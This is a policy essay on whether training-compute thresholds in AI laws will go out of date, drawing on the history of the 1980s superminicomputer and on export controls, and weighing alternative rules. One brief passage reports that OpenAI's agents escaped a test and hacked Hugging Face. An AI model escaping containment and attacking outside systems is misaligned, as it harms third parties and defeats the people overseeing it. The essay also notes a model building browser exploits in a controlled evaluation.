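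One reply to Ord is that the leading companies can buy extra computation too. Heim and Koessler had pointed out that some improvements after training work better on larger models, so a large model may keep its lead if everyone spends the same. But that lead doesn't make the smaller model any safer. A better objection is that once a company has trained a capable model, every user benefits from that training, but each user has to pay for every long computation. A weaker model with a lot of computation is therefore mainly dangerous when used by people with money and a specific target.

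Ansari argues that training compute remains useful for initial screening, but that regulation can't rely on it alone and governments also need rules for how people run finished models. This is a middle position, and Ansari reports that the literature is moving the same way.

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November 2026 that combined chip sales with measurements of how well chips run agents. Epoch AI put the growth in computing capacity itself at 2.6-fold, so the same amount of raw computing power could run almost 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated that the hardware produced over the next two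 years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones.

The computation a model uses when it runs can cause a training-compute threshold to miss dangerous models. It also makes the ranking of models by capability depend on the user's budget. The number of training operations doesn't reflect either effect.

### How far the followers trail

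A threshold that covers only the leading models can still be useful if other models take years to catch up. But smaller models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, catch up much sooner than that.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in three sizes on the same day in August 2025. They scored 150, 146 and 141 on Epoch's index. The smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 15 points above GPT-4 and about a point below Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been Anthropic's flagship less than six months earlier.

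In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026), who writes about language models, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The highest-scoring model overall, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

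The lag has varied. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on METR's data on task length. But in October, Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro on a different index at two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and three below the leader (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

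Public tests may overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, even without meaning to. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public tests but eight to ten months on eight private ones.

Training each of the open-weight models in the table above took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Yet one of them, Kimi K2.5, performed nearly as well as the best closed model of the previous summer. Open-weight models don't necessarily use this little compute, and newer ones may well have exceeded the threshold.

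In some dangerous skills, open-weight models lag further behind closed ones, but the lag is still short enough to matter. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model at hacking-related tasks and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In a controlled test Epoch then ran (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), GLM-5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

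Training Z.ai's GLM-4.7, from December 2025, took about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25. GLM-5.3 may have taken more, but if its total is also below the threshold, the threshold alone would not have brought it to the Commission's attention. Tests on the closed models that reached the same level first could still have warned officials, giving them about half a year to prepare before anyone could download a model that capable.

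## Whether the superminicomputer is a sound precedent for AI thresholds

No one seems to have published an argument that AI thresholds will go the way of the superminicomputer, but the two histories suggest one:

1. "Supermini" was a name for powerful minicomputers, and people decided which machines deserved it by proxies for power, such as a 32-bit word.
2. Progress made those proxies common.
3. The name then stopped separating one kind of machine from another.
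4. Training compute is also a proxy, for what an AI model can do.
5. Progress acts on training compute in the same way.
6. So thresholds on training compute will stop separating the models that need watching from the rest.

Premises 1 to 4 are true with some qualifications. Premise 5 is only half true, and that changes which mistakes a compute threshold makes.

### What the supermini record supports

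Datapro more or less admitted that it used a proxy. In July 1985 *All About Supermini Systems* called its own definition "somewhat restrictive" because it left out 16-bit systems "no matter how powerful". Besides power, the name reflected price, product family and the maker's advertising, and Datapro applied even the price test loosely. *All About Superminis* for May 1981 pictured the Wang VS 100, whose base price of $19,000 was below the bottom of the survey's price range, about $30,000.

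Premise 2 holds for word length but not for price. By the late 1980s anyone could buy a full 32-bit processor on a chip. But progress can't make a high price common, and Datapro raised its minimum price in 1988 to keep cheaper machines out of the category. Large disk systems and support for hundreds of terminals spread more slowly than the 32-bit word.

The word "supermini" did stop being useful for telling machines apart. In April 1984, *All About Superminis* cited a projection that superminis would soon make up 46.2 percent of minicomputer sales. In January 1988, *All About Supermini Systems* covered machines that ran at anywhere from 0.5 to 200 MIPS.

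Yet the blurring did little commercial harm at first. The 1986 edition of *All About Supermini Systems* found that superminis had "the most potential for confusion in system definition" of any medium-sized systems, and in the same passage called the market "booming". Buyers could tolerate a vague name because they read the rest of the specification sheet before paying. But a regulator applying a law based on one number can consider other information only if the law provides for it.

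### Two kinds of progress

Supporters of compute thresholds accept premise 4. MIRI, a research institute, wants strict international limits on AI, and its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that operations track capability only "roughly".

Word length and training compute go out of date as proxies for different reasons. A 32-bit address could reach as much memory in 1988 as in 1975, and word length became uninformative only because nearly every machine had a 32-bit word. Training compute goes out of date because developers can train a more capable model with 10^25 operations each year.

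Cheaper chips let more developers reach a training-compute threshold, much as cheap microprocessors made 32-bit words more widely available. Better training methods, which reduce the compute needed to build a given model, have no close counterpart in the supermini's history. Engineers found ways around the 16-bit limit, but they could not make a 16-bit number express more values. A test for 32-bit words therefore went wrong mostly by covering too many machines, whereas a compute threshold covers more models each year and also misses models that once would have taken more compute than the threshold.

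The clearest evidence of this came from Anthropic on December 4, 2026. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These included models that had advanced the frontier of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, also from 2026, took nearly 10^27, according to *New York Times* figures cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. So two leading companies had frontier models on opposite sides of the American threshold of 10^26 within a year of California's law taking effect. However, McCandlish said "most", and Anthropic's largest models may well exceed 10^26.

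McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, and OpenAI's data fit this account. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Public estimates of training compute show no jump of that size, so better methods or better data probably explain most of the acceleration. But only some of the 13 models came out after the acceleration began, and a sample of one company's code may not represent text in general.

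*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this kind of loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. The faster improvement is therefore separate from whatever reinforcement learning added.

Many new methods mainly help developers who already have a lot of compute (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). A small laboratory therefore can't benefit from the leaders' methods the way a small company could benefit from Motorola's chips. The supermini case differs in this respect, but the difference matters little for developers training models with just under 10^25 or 10^26 operations, who have enough compute to benefit from the new methods.

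Whether the superminicomputer is a sound precedent depends on what a threshold is supposed to separate. A threshold of 10^26 no longer separates the leading models from the rest. A threshold of 10^25 does this better, though several capable open-weight models were trained with only about half that much compute. Both still have some use as a first filter, since a model far above either one is still very likely to be among the more capable.

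In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. But California said that the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a threshold of 10^26 operations. The law might also have excluded the incident because it wasn't severe enough. SB 53 is mainly about catastrophes, which the California State Assembly analysis describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI later asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

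### How far the differences help

A threshold can fail even if its number stays fixed. Thirty-two bits is the same quantity in any year, but it failed as a test for powerful computers. Someone might object that the meaning of "supermini" changed between 1981 and 1988 while 10^25 operations stays the same, but this compares a word with a number, when the relevant comparison is between 32 bits and 10^25 operations.

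The AI counterpart of "supermini" is "frontier model", which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) calls "a moving label that EU and US state laws pin to compute". California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page explains that the department must consider every year whether that definition still fits models "at the frontier". Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, August 2026) argues for letting the definition move. A fixed number protects a law from definition drift, but not from the other three problems.

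Training compute also differs from the old criteria because it measures the process of making a model, not the finished product. Developers can therefore estimate it in advance, but outsiders find it harder to check. A customer could test the claims in a supermini's brochure by running a program on the machine, but nobody can reliably work out a model's training compute by using the model.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the existing rules provides an independent technical way to verify the compute totals that developers report or to find unreported training runs. MIRI thinks that monitoring the chips could provide one. Until somebody builds such a system, AI thresholds will remain more exposed to metric failure than the supermini label was.

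Datapro could redefine its class whenever it liked, and little depended on the result, whereas a statute binds people and stays the same until amended. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. To satisfy opponents, lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

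The supermini definition lasted as long as it did because Datapro kept editing it, which hid its flaws. Stability is usually a virtue in a law, but a statute with the same flaws will look out of date sooner because legislators can't keep editing it.

People also disagree about where to set a binding threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that a federal bill with the lower figure would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The next month he added that compliance costs would favor rich companies over small ones, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). *Computing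 Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* had already listed barriers to competition and regulatory capture among the objections to licensing large amounts of compute.

McCandlish answers that the lower line may burden Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals and so has more models between the two figures. That could well be true, but it doesn't refute Sacks, because a large company can absorb a burden that would put a small one out of business. Sacks is also right about "eventually". At the current rate of improvement in chips, the cost of 10^25 operations will fall from about $14 million to about $2 million in five years. But most start-ups build products on other companies' models and have no reason to spend even $2 million on training one from scratch, so "most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration.

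The last difference is that cheaper machines overtook the supermini as its makers moved upmarket, while AI leaders keep raising their own compute. Parekh's figures for OpenAI run from 1.8 × 10^19 operations for GPT-1 in 2018 to nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra, or about ninefold growth a year. But DEC also kept building faster VAXes, and cheap machines still reached the speed of its old ones.

The same thing can happen in AI. In an older projection by CNAS, a Washington research institute, a few rich companies remain alone at the frontier while the cost of training a model to any given level falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. The largest training runs would then move further above a fixed threshold, while the smallest run that can produce a dangerous ability would move below it. Because the largest runs keep growing, the threshold would always cover somebody, but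 it would miss dangerous models trained with less compute.

### Models, training runs and developers

The numbers in AI laws may be precise, but they apply to models, training runs and developers, and the boundaries of these categories are as disputed as those of the superminicomputer.

It can be unclear when a new version counts as a new model. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) raised Anthropic's announcement in *backslashN's Shortform*, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, tried to work out which Claude models it covered. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.2 was Fable 5.0 with more training and that Opus 5.0 might be an earlier stage of Opus 5.5. If so, several products with different names and release dates share most of their training. Datapro had a similar problem with the VAX line and relied on family history. A regulator would need the developer's records to tell whether Opus 5.0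 and Opus 5.5 have separate training-compute totals or share one that keeps growing.

Nesov's revision of an earlier estimate shows how much such estimates depend on the details of a training run. He had guessed that the first training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations on the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, using 8-bit numbers. After the announcement, he thought 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers were more likely. Half the chips at about half the speed perform about a quarter of the operations, or roughly 7.5 × 10^25. An informed outsider's estimate for the same models therefore fell from three times the American threshold to below it, mostly because he changed two assumptions that Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

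The definition of "developer" also has gaps. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second acquires the model and adds 4 × 10^25, the total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model by California's definition. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power on the model to meet that definition, and on a literal reading neither company qualifies.

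The law includes affiliates when it measures a company's revenue but doesn't mention them when it measures compute, so the two companies might even have the same owner. A court might reject such an arrangement. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices California faces as it puts the law into effect.

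In the 1980s, makers often wanted their machines to be classed as superminicomputers. IBM began using "supermini" for machines that everyone had regarded as mainframes, because the label helped to sell them. A legal threshold mostly reverses this incentive, since a developer just below it saves money and paperwork. Stretching a legal category can also do more harm than stretching a trade label, which does little worse than confuse buyers. The developer may escape the tests meant to find dangerous models.

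### Three laws of 1981

Suppose a legislature in 1981 had wanted to track computing powerful enough to help design weapons, and had considered three laws. The first would cover 32-bit computers, the second machines faster than 1 MIPS, and the third computations of more than 10^13 operations. If each instruction counts as one operation, a 1-MIPS machine takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^13 operations, so the speed limit and the limit on total operations roughly match.

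| Law | Definition drift | Rising coverage | Weakening proxy | Metric failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit computers | Yes, over which part must be 32 bits wide | Yes, by the late 1980s | Yes | Yes, once faster machines have 64-bit words |
| Machines above 1 MIPS | Only if officials change how they measure speed | Yes, and soonest | Yes, as people link slower machines | Yes, between different product families |
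| Computations above 10^13 operations | Yes, over what counts as one computation | Yes, but later | Yes, as methods improve | Yes, where nobody can count |

The law on 32-bit computers would have caused arguments from the start, over cases such as Interdata's 7/32, which was only partly a 32-bit machine, and Harris's 48-bit computers. By October 1983, IDC's report on the lower end of the 32-bit market had to cover mainframes, minicomputers, small business computers and microcomputers. A literal reading would also have exempted Elxsi's powerful System 6400, because it had a 64-bit word. Today the law would apply to the simple 32-bit chips in many household appliances but not to most phones.

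The speed limit is much clearer, but DEC's VAX-11/780, the best-known supermini, was rated at exactly one MIPS. Whether it was "above 1 MIPS" would have depended on rounding, and DEC would have had a strong incentive to round down. By 1988 the limit would have left out the slowest superminis and treated a 2-MIPS machine the same as a 200-MIPS one.

The limit on total operations would have gone out of date more slowly. A 20-MIPS Motorola 68040 machine bought in 1990 would have run at 20 times the speed limit, but it would have had to run continuously for almost six days to reach 10^13 operations. Few people had jobs that long. Eventually, though, faster hardware makes this limit outdated too. An AI chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second reaches 10^13 in a fortieth of a second.

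The law would also have needed a rule for a user who stopped at 9 × 10^12 operations, saved the results and started a "new" computation from them. AI laws can handle this case more easily, because the operations all go into one model and a regulator can add them up across interruptions. The problem comes back when developers merge models, distill them or pass them to another company.

Some proposals for international AI agreements limit both computing speed and total operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists two that would prohibit training above 10^27 operations. One would also prohibit speeds above 10^20 operations a second. A machine at that limit would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the prohibited total, the same time as in the 1981 example. The other sets the speed limit at 10^19, which raises the time to more than three years. Adding a speed limit lets inspectors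 look for large machines, which are easier to find than long computations, but both limits will go out of date as hardware and methods improve.

### Whether export controls are the closer precedent

Writers who look for precedents for AI controls tend to choose export law. *Mind the Gap* (2024), on military uses of AI, places AI controls in a history that includes the strict controls on encryption, which governments relaxed after a long debate in the 1990s. It finds that the spread of AI raises many of the same problems, and recommends that controls focus on training data. Encryption is a good comparison for models that anyone can download, since programs and trained models are both files that people can easily copy, but it is less helpful for deciding where to set a compute threshold.

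*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) more directly connects the compute thresholds in President Biden's order with the recent controls on chips, treating them as parts of the same regulatory approach. It argues that the chip controls rest on the assumption that more training is the main way to make models more capable, and that this assumption has become doubtful. None of these writers mentions the superminicomputer.

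The speed limits from CoCom to MTOPS resemble AI thresholds more than the supermini does. They were legally binding numbers, used as proxies for dangerous uses that officials found hard to specify. Firms lobbied over them, Congress slowed their revision, and users got around them by combining machines that were each within the limit.

The two kinds of threshold have appeared in the same rule. The AI Diffusion Rule limited chip exports and also, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes, used 10^26 training operations to identify "controlled models". Biden's order set a threshold for training and another for computing clusters above 10^20 operations a second. The cluster threshold applied only if the cluster's internal network carried more than 100 gigabits a second, so it took account of how well the machines were linked.

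Export control is therefore the closer precedent for anyone drafting or amending an AI law. The supermini is more useful for understanding what happens to words such as "frontier", which lawmakers use as though everyone agreed on their meaning. It also shows that a class can lose its boundaries simply because the technology improves. That is harder to see in the export record, where buyers were trying to get around the rules.

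Export control is also an imperfect guide, because the MTOPS limits only went up. Officials raised them when fast computers had become too common to control, while the computing power a weapons designer needed stayed much the same. With AI, cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold and better methods are a reason to lower it, so Sacks and Anthropic can both cite progress and ask for opposite changes. Heim and Koessler had foreseen pressure in both directions. Soviet scientists also used better mathematics to get more out of slow computers, but there is no sign that Western governments responded by lowering a limit, which is the change Anthropic wants for AI.

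## Ways to revise or replace a compute threshold

Legislators whose compute threshold has gone out of date can change the number, make it adjust automatically, add a second test or use a different kind of rule. Two hypothetical firms help compare these options. A small firm trains a highly capable general model with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large firm trains a model that only forecasts the weather with 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold. Someone worried about catastrophes would want the rule to cover the small firm's model but not the large firm's.

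A threshold based only on a count of operations does the opposite, and changing the number would not help, because the count ranks the two models in the wrong order. Existing laws exclude the weather model by requiring generality. The EU's Act applies only to models that display "significant generality" and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, according to the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu. California's law likewise requires a model "designed for generality of output", as the law firm Goodwin (2025) explains. A short definition therefore solves the large firm's case, but the small firm's case is harder to solve.

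### Changing the number

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a regulation made under a power the Act gives it. Pinsent Masons describes this as a duty to update the threshold when necessary, which leaves the Commission to judge when that is. The European Parliament and the national governments don't have to pass a new law, but they have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it more than doubles in six months. Congress once built a delay of the same length into US export limits.

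So far the Commission has taken much longer than that to decide whether to act. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that France asked in January 2025 for a new threshold by August 2, when the rules for general-purpose models would start to apply. By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also supported a revision.

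In February 2026 the Commission had tentatively scheduled a delegated act for that year, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), but in April it still had not committed to one. Parliament and the governments amended the Act in 2026, mainly to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October. The Commission's website still gives 10^25 as the threshold. In the nearly two years since France's request, the largest training runs would have grown about twentyfold if they had kept to their trend.

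Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26, because they think 10^25 covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In their view, compute thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also suggest reviewing the threshold every six months. Training compute roughly doubles in that time, so officials would have to allow for that growth when setting each threshold. A training run typically takes two to six months, so a company could start one under the old threshold and finish it under the new one. Officials could give companies some warning by publishing non-binding forecasts of future thresholds.

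Such forecasts would be rough. The same study's projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

Raising the threshold is a quick fix when it covers more and more models. If compute becomes a weaker proxy for capability, the threshold has to be lowered, which brings old and weak models back into scope. Erben and colleagues regard lowering it as a last resort, and note that it might need an extra condition, such as a development date, to exclude those models. They also say that no number would work if developers kept reusing the same large models and improving them with further training that used little compute, because capabilities could then advance while total compute hardly changed. In 2025 they saw no sign of this. An agency that also writes the rules for counting compute, as the Commission does, can fix some problems with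 the metric by changing those rules, though this somewhat changes what "10^25 operations" means.

California instead has a scheduled review, in which its Department of Technology recommends changes every year, including to the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (Morrison Foerster, 2025). In principle this could fix any of the four problems, since the department can propose new criteria as well as new numbers, but only the Legislature can adopt them. SB 53 was introduced on January 7, 2025, and took effect almost a year later, on January 1, 2026. At the same pace, a change that the department recommended in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028, when the largest training runs might be five times as big.

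This system gives companies plenty of warning, perhaps too much. Erben and colleagues worry that developers would time their work and disclosures around known review dates. In California the greater risk is probably that a review leads to no change in the threshold. A law could instead make the number expire unless the Legislature renewed it, as the National Academies subpanel proposed for computer export controls in 1991.

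### Letting the number move by itself

A law could also contain a formula, so that nobody has to act. The simplest one raises the threshold by a fixed rate r each year:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × (1 + r)^t

A developer can work out the threshold for any future date, but the result depends heavily on r. Suppose legislators set the threshold at a tenth of the largest existing run and raised it fivefold a year, to match the growth in the largest runs since 2020. If the runs then grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the supply of computing power has, the threshold would double relative to the largest run every year. After log 10 / log 2, or about 3.3 years, it would overtake the largest run, and the law would cover nobody even though no official had decided to end its coverage.

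Indexing the threshold to the price of computation avoids some of this guesswork. If a dollar buys 49 percent more operations each year, a threshold of 10^25 would rise to about 3.3 × 10^25 after three years. The $100 million test in California's vetoed SB 1047 would have worked much the same way. Price indexing cancels the increase in coverage caused by cheaper hardware, but budgets have grown faster than hardware has improved, so more models would still exceed the threshold. Someone would also have to publish one official price, even though Google pays far less for computing on its own chips than Nvidia's customers do.

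A threshold that rises on a schedule also gives companies a reason to delay training runs. A company planning a run 20 percent above the price-indexed threshold could avoid the law by waiting five and a half months. Few leading developers would accept such a delay, but a company far behind them might.

Neither formula corrects for compute becoming a weaker proxy for capability. A threshold meant to track a given capability should fall as training methods improve. If their efficiency triples each year, the threshold after three years would be about 90 times lower than the price-indexed figure. A legislature therefore has to decide whether to regulate expensive models or capable ones before it can decide whether the threshold should rise or fall.

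A third possibility is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* describes a scheme in which a regulator would identify the largest existing model at the start of each quarter, then cover any model trained in the next three months with at least a tenth as much compute. Past data suggest that this would keep the workload fairly steady. The total number of notable models above 10^23 operations rose from 2 in 2020 to 54 in 2023, while the number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest was 7, then 19, 16 and 11. A narrower band, within a factor of about three, would cover a median of 6 to 8 models a year through 2028. The forecasts are uncertain, and the 90 percent range for the wider band in 2028 is 7 to 35 models.

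Ranking models by training compute would make the workload even steadier. For research purposes, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) defines a frontier model as one that was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. This needs data only on the largest training runs, whereas a percentile also depends on how many small models are counted. A ranking would be awkward as law, since a company could not tell whether its model was in the top ten without knowing how much compute its rivals had used.

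All relative thresholds share this problem to some extent, because developers often keep their largest runs secret, and the largest run of all might take place in a country whose companies don't report to the regulator. Erben and colleagues add that leading laboratories could disclose information selectively to influence the threshold.

With a relative threshold, one company's larger training run can also exempt another company's models. If OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would now be close to 10^26, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it without being any less capable. A relative threshold therefore suits the EU's relative definition of capability better than it suits the American state laws, which are meant to prevent catastrophes.

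### Adding revenue or spending

The $500 million revenue tests in California, New York and Illinois protect small companies from the heaviest duties without any change to the compute threshold. A revenue figure also goes out of date more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation at 3 percent a year, $500 million would lose about a quarter of its real value in ten years. Over the same period, the cost of a fixed number of operations would fall by about 98 percent if chips kept improving at the recent rate.

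A law can add a revenue test to its compute threshold. If a company must exceed both limits, the revenue test can only remove companies from the law's coverage. If exceeding either limit is enough, it can only add companies, and some will be large firms with harmless models. Neither version measures what a model can do, and the legislature would still have to pass a law to change either number. A company might also move revenue to an affiliate, which is why California counts affiliates together.

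### Judging models one at a time

The Commission's power to designate models below the EU's threshold could reach the small firm. Officials can use it on their own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Commission's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
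- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- test results, including how autonomous the model is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

Even this list of judgments contains a threshold. Some risks, such as bias, become serious only when many people use a model, so *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the same series as Erben and colleagues', proposes a way to measure reach. Datapro also switched to several criteria in 1988, after word length stopped being informative.

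Designation is a good remedy for a weakening proxy because officials can consider any relevant evidence, but they first have to notice the model. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The median forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* was 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about two per staff member, not counting any models below the threshold.

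Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission has also put off further work on the designation criteria. The small firm therefore can't easily predict whether the Commission would designate its model.

Erben and colleagues suggest that officials could compare each model's test scores with its reported training compute and investigate models that score unusually well for that compute. They propose this mainly to detect false reports, but it might also help officials revise a threshold, because it would find honest companies with very efficient methods.

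Rebuttal handles the opposite error by letting a company whose model exceeds the 10^25 threshold argue that the model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", in the words that Pinsent Masons quotes from the Act. This is hard to show when the company first has to notify the Commission, because the model may not exist yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that the company could compare its planned model with existing ones. In 2025, Bengio and other experts wanted to add a rebuttal mechanism, presumably because they found the existing one too narrow. A broader mechanism would spare more companies the full duties, but officials would have to study every case.

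Officials can also judge models without publishing any criteria. In August 2026 the advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Outsiders can't see when a secret standard goes out of date, and companies can't design models to fall just below it. But companies also can't know whether they will be allowed to release a model before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

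### Testing what models can do

A legislature concerned with capability could set a threshold on test scores. A law covering every model that scores above 145 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would include GPT-5 and Grok 4, as well as Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which each took less than 10^25 operations to train. It would exclude GPT-4, which exceeds the compute threshold but is now far behind newer models. Using test scores would avoid relying on compute as a proxy for capability, which it predicts less and less well. The number of covered models would still rise as more developers reached any fixed score, but each additional model would at least have the ability that worried the legislature.

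Capability is hard to measure precisely. Qwen3-235B's score has an uncertainty range of 142 to 153, so its developer could argue that the true score is below 145. Tests also saturate as models approach perfect scores, so the agency would have to replace them and decide which score on the new test matches the old threshold. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that benchmarks don't yet offer enough legal certainty because they saturate, change often and follow no standard method. It supports using compute "for now", partly because developers must track it anyway to work out their energy use, and asks for capability tests as an optional alternative.

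In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) raise the more basic objection that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its model if the law covers the company only once the model shows one. Yet the public relies heavily on those companies to find out what their models can do. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main purposes of regulation is to learn which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them, so whether a law applies shouldn't depend on already knowing this.

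A law can also name capabilities without specifying a test for them. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Congress has not passed it. In November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, in the magazine *Reason*, objected that the bill would cover AI that people already use. That month, Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

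Any legal definition of AI based on what it can do carries this risk, whoever is right about the bill. An ability that seems remote to a drafter may already exist in some form, and a court would have to decide how much of it is enough to meet the definition. Compute thresholds may be poor guides to danger, but developers can usually tell whether their existing models exceed them.

### Regulating companies

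Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the threshold to companies instead. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an example, and say a law could count only spending on computation.

They compare AI with banking, where regulators supervise the whole firm because its products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the firm can make a safe product dangerous. Drug regulators approve products one by one, which works because drugs take years to develop and don't usually become riskier after they leave the factory.

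A company-based rule avoids many arguments about what to count. Suppose a company uses a covered model to invent a more efficient design, then trains a second model with that design below the compute threshold. Lawyers could debate whether the second model should count because it came from the first. Under the Carnegie proposal, the answer wouldn't matter, because the company would have to report regularly on major new capabilities in any of its models. No one would have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one, either.

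The rule would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or link hundreds of small models into a system as dangerous as one large one. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

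Legislators would still have to update the dollar figure, though the paper argues that they could do so less often because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. But those companies' spending can grow quickly. Anthropic spent over 20 times as much on computation and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. The sample text might not count the cost of serving customers, in which case accountants would have to separate that cost from the cost of research done on the same chips. The text also defines the research it covers partly by whether the research aims at abilities comparable to "typical human cognition", which invites the same disputes as other capability-based definitions.

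A company might try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the trick would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier.

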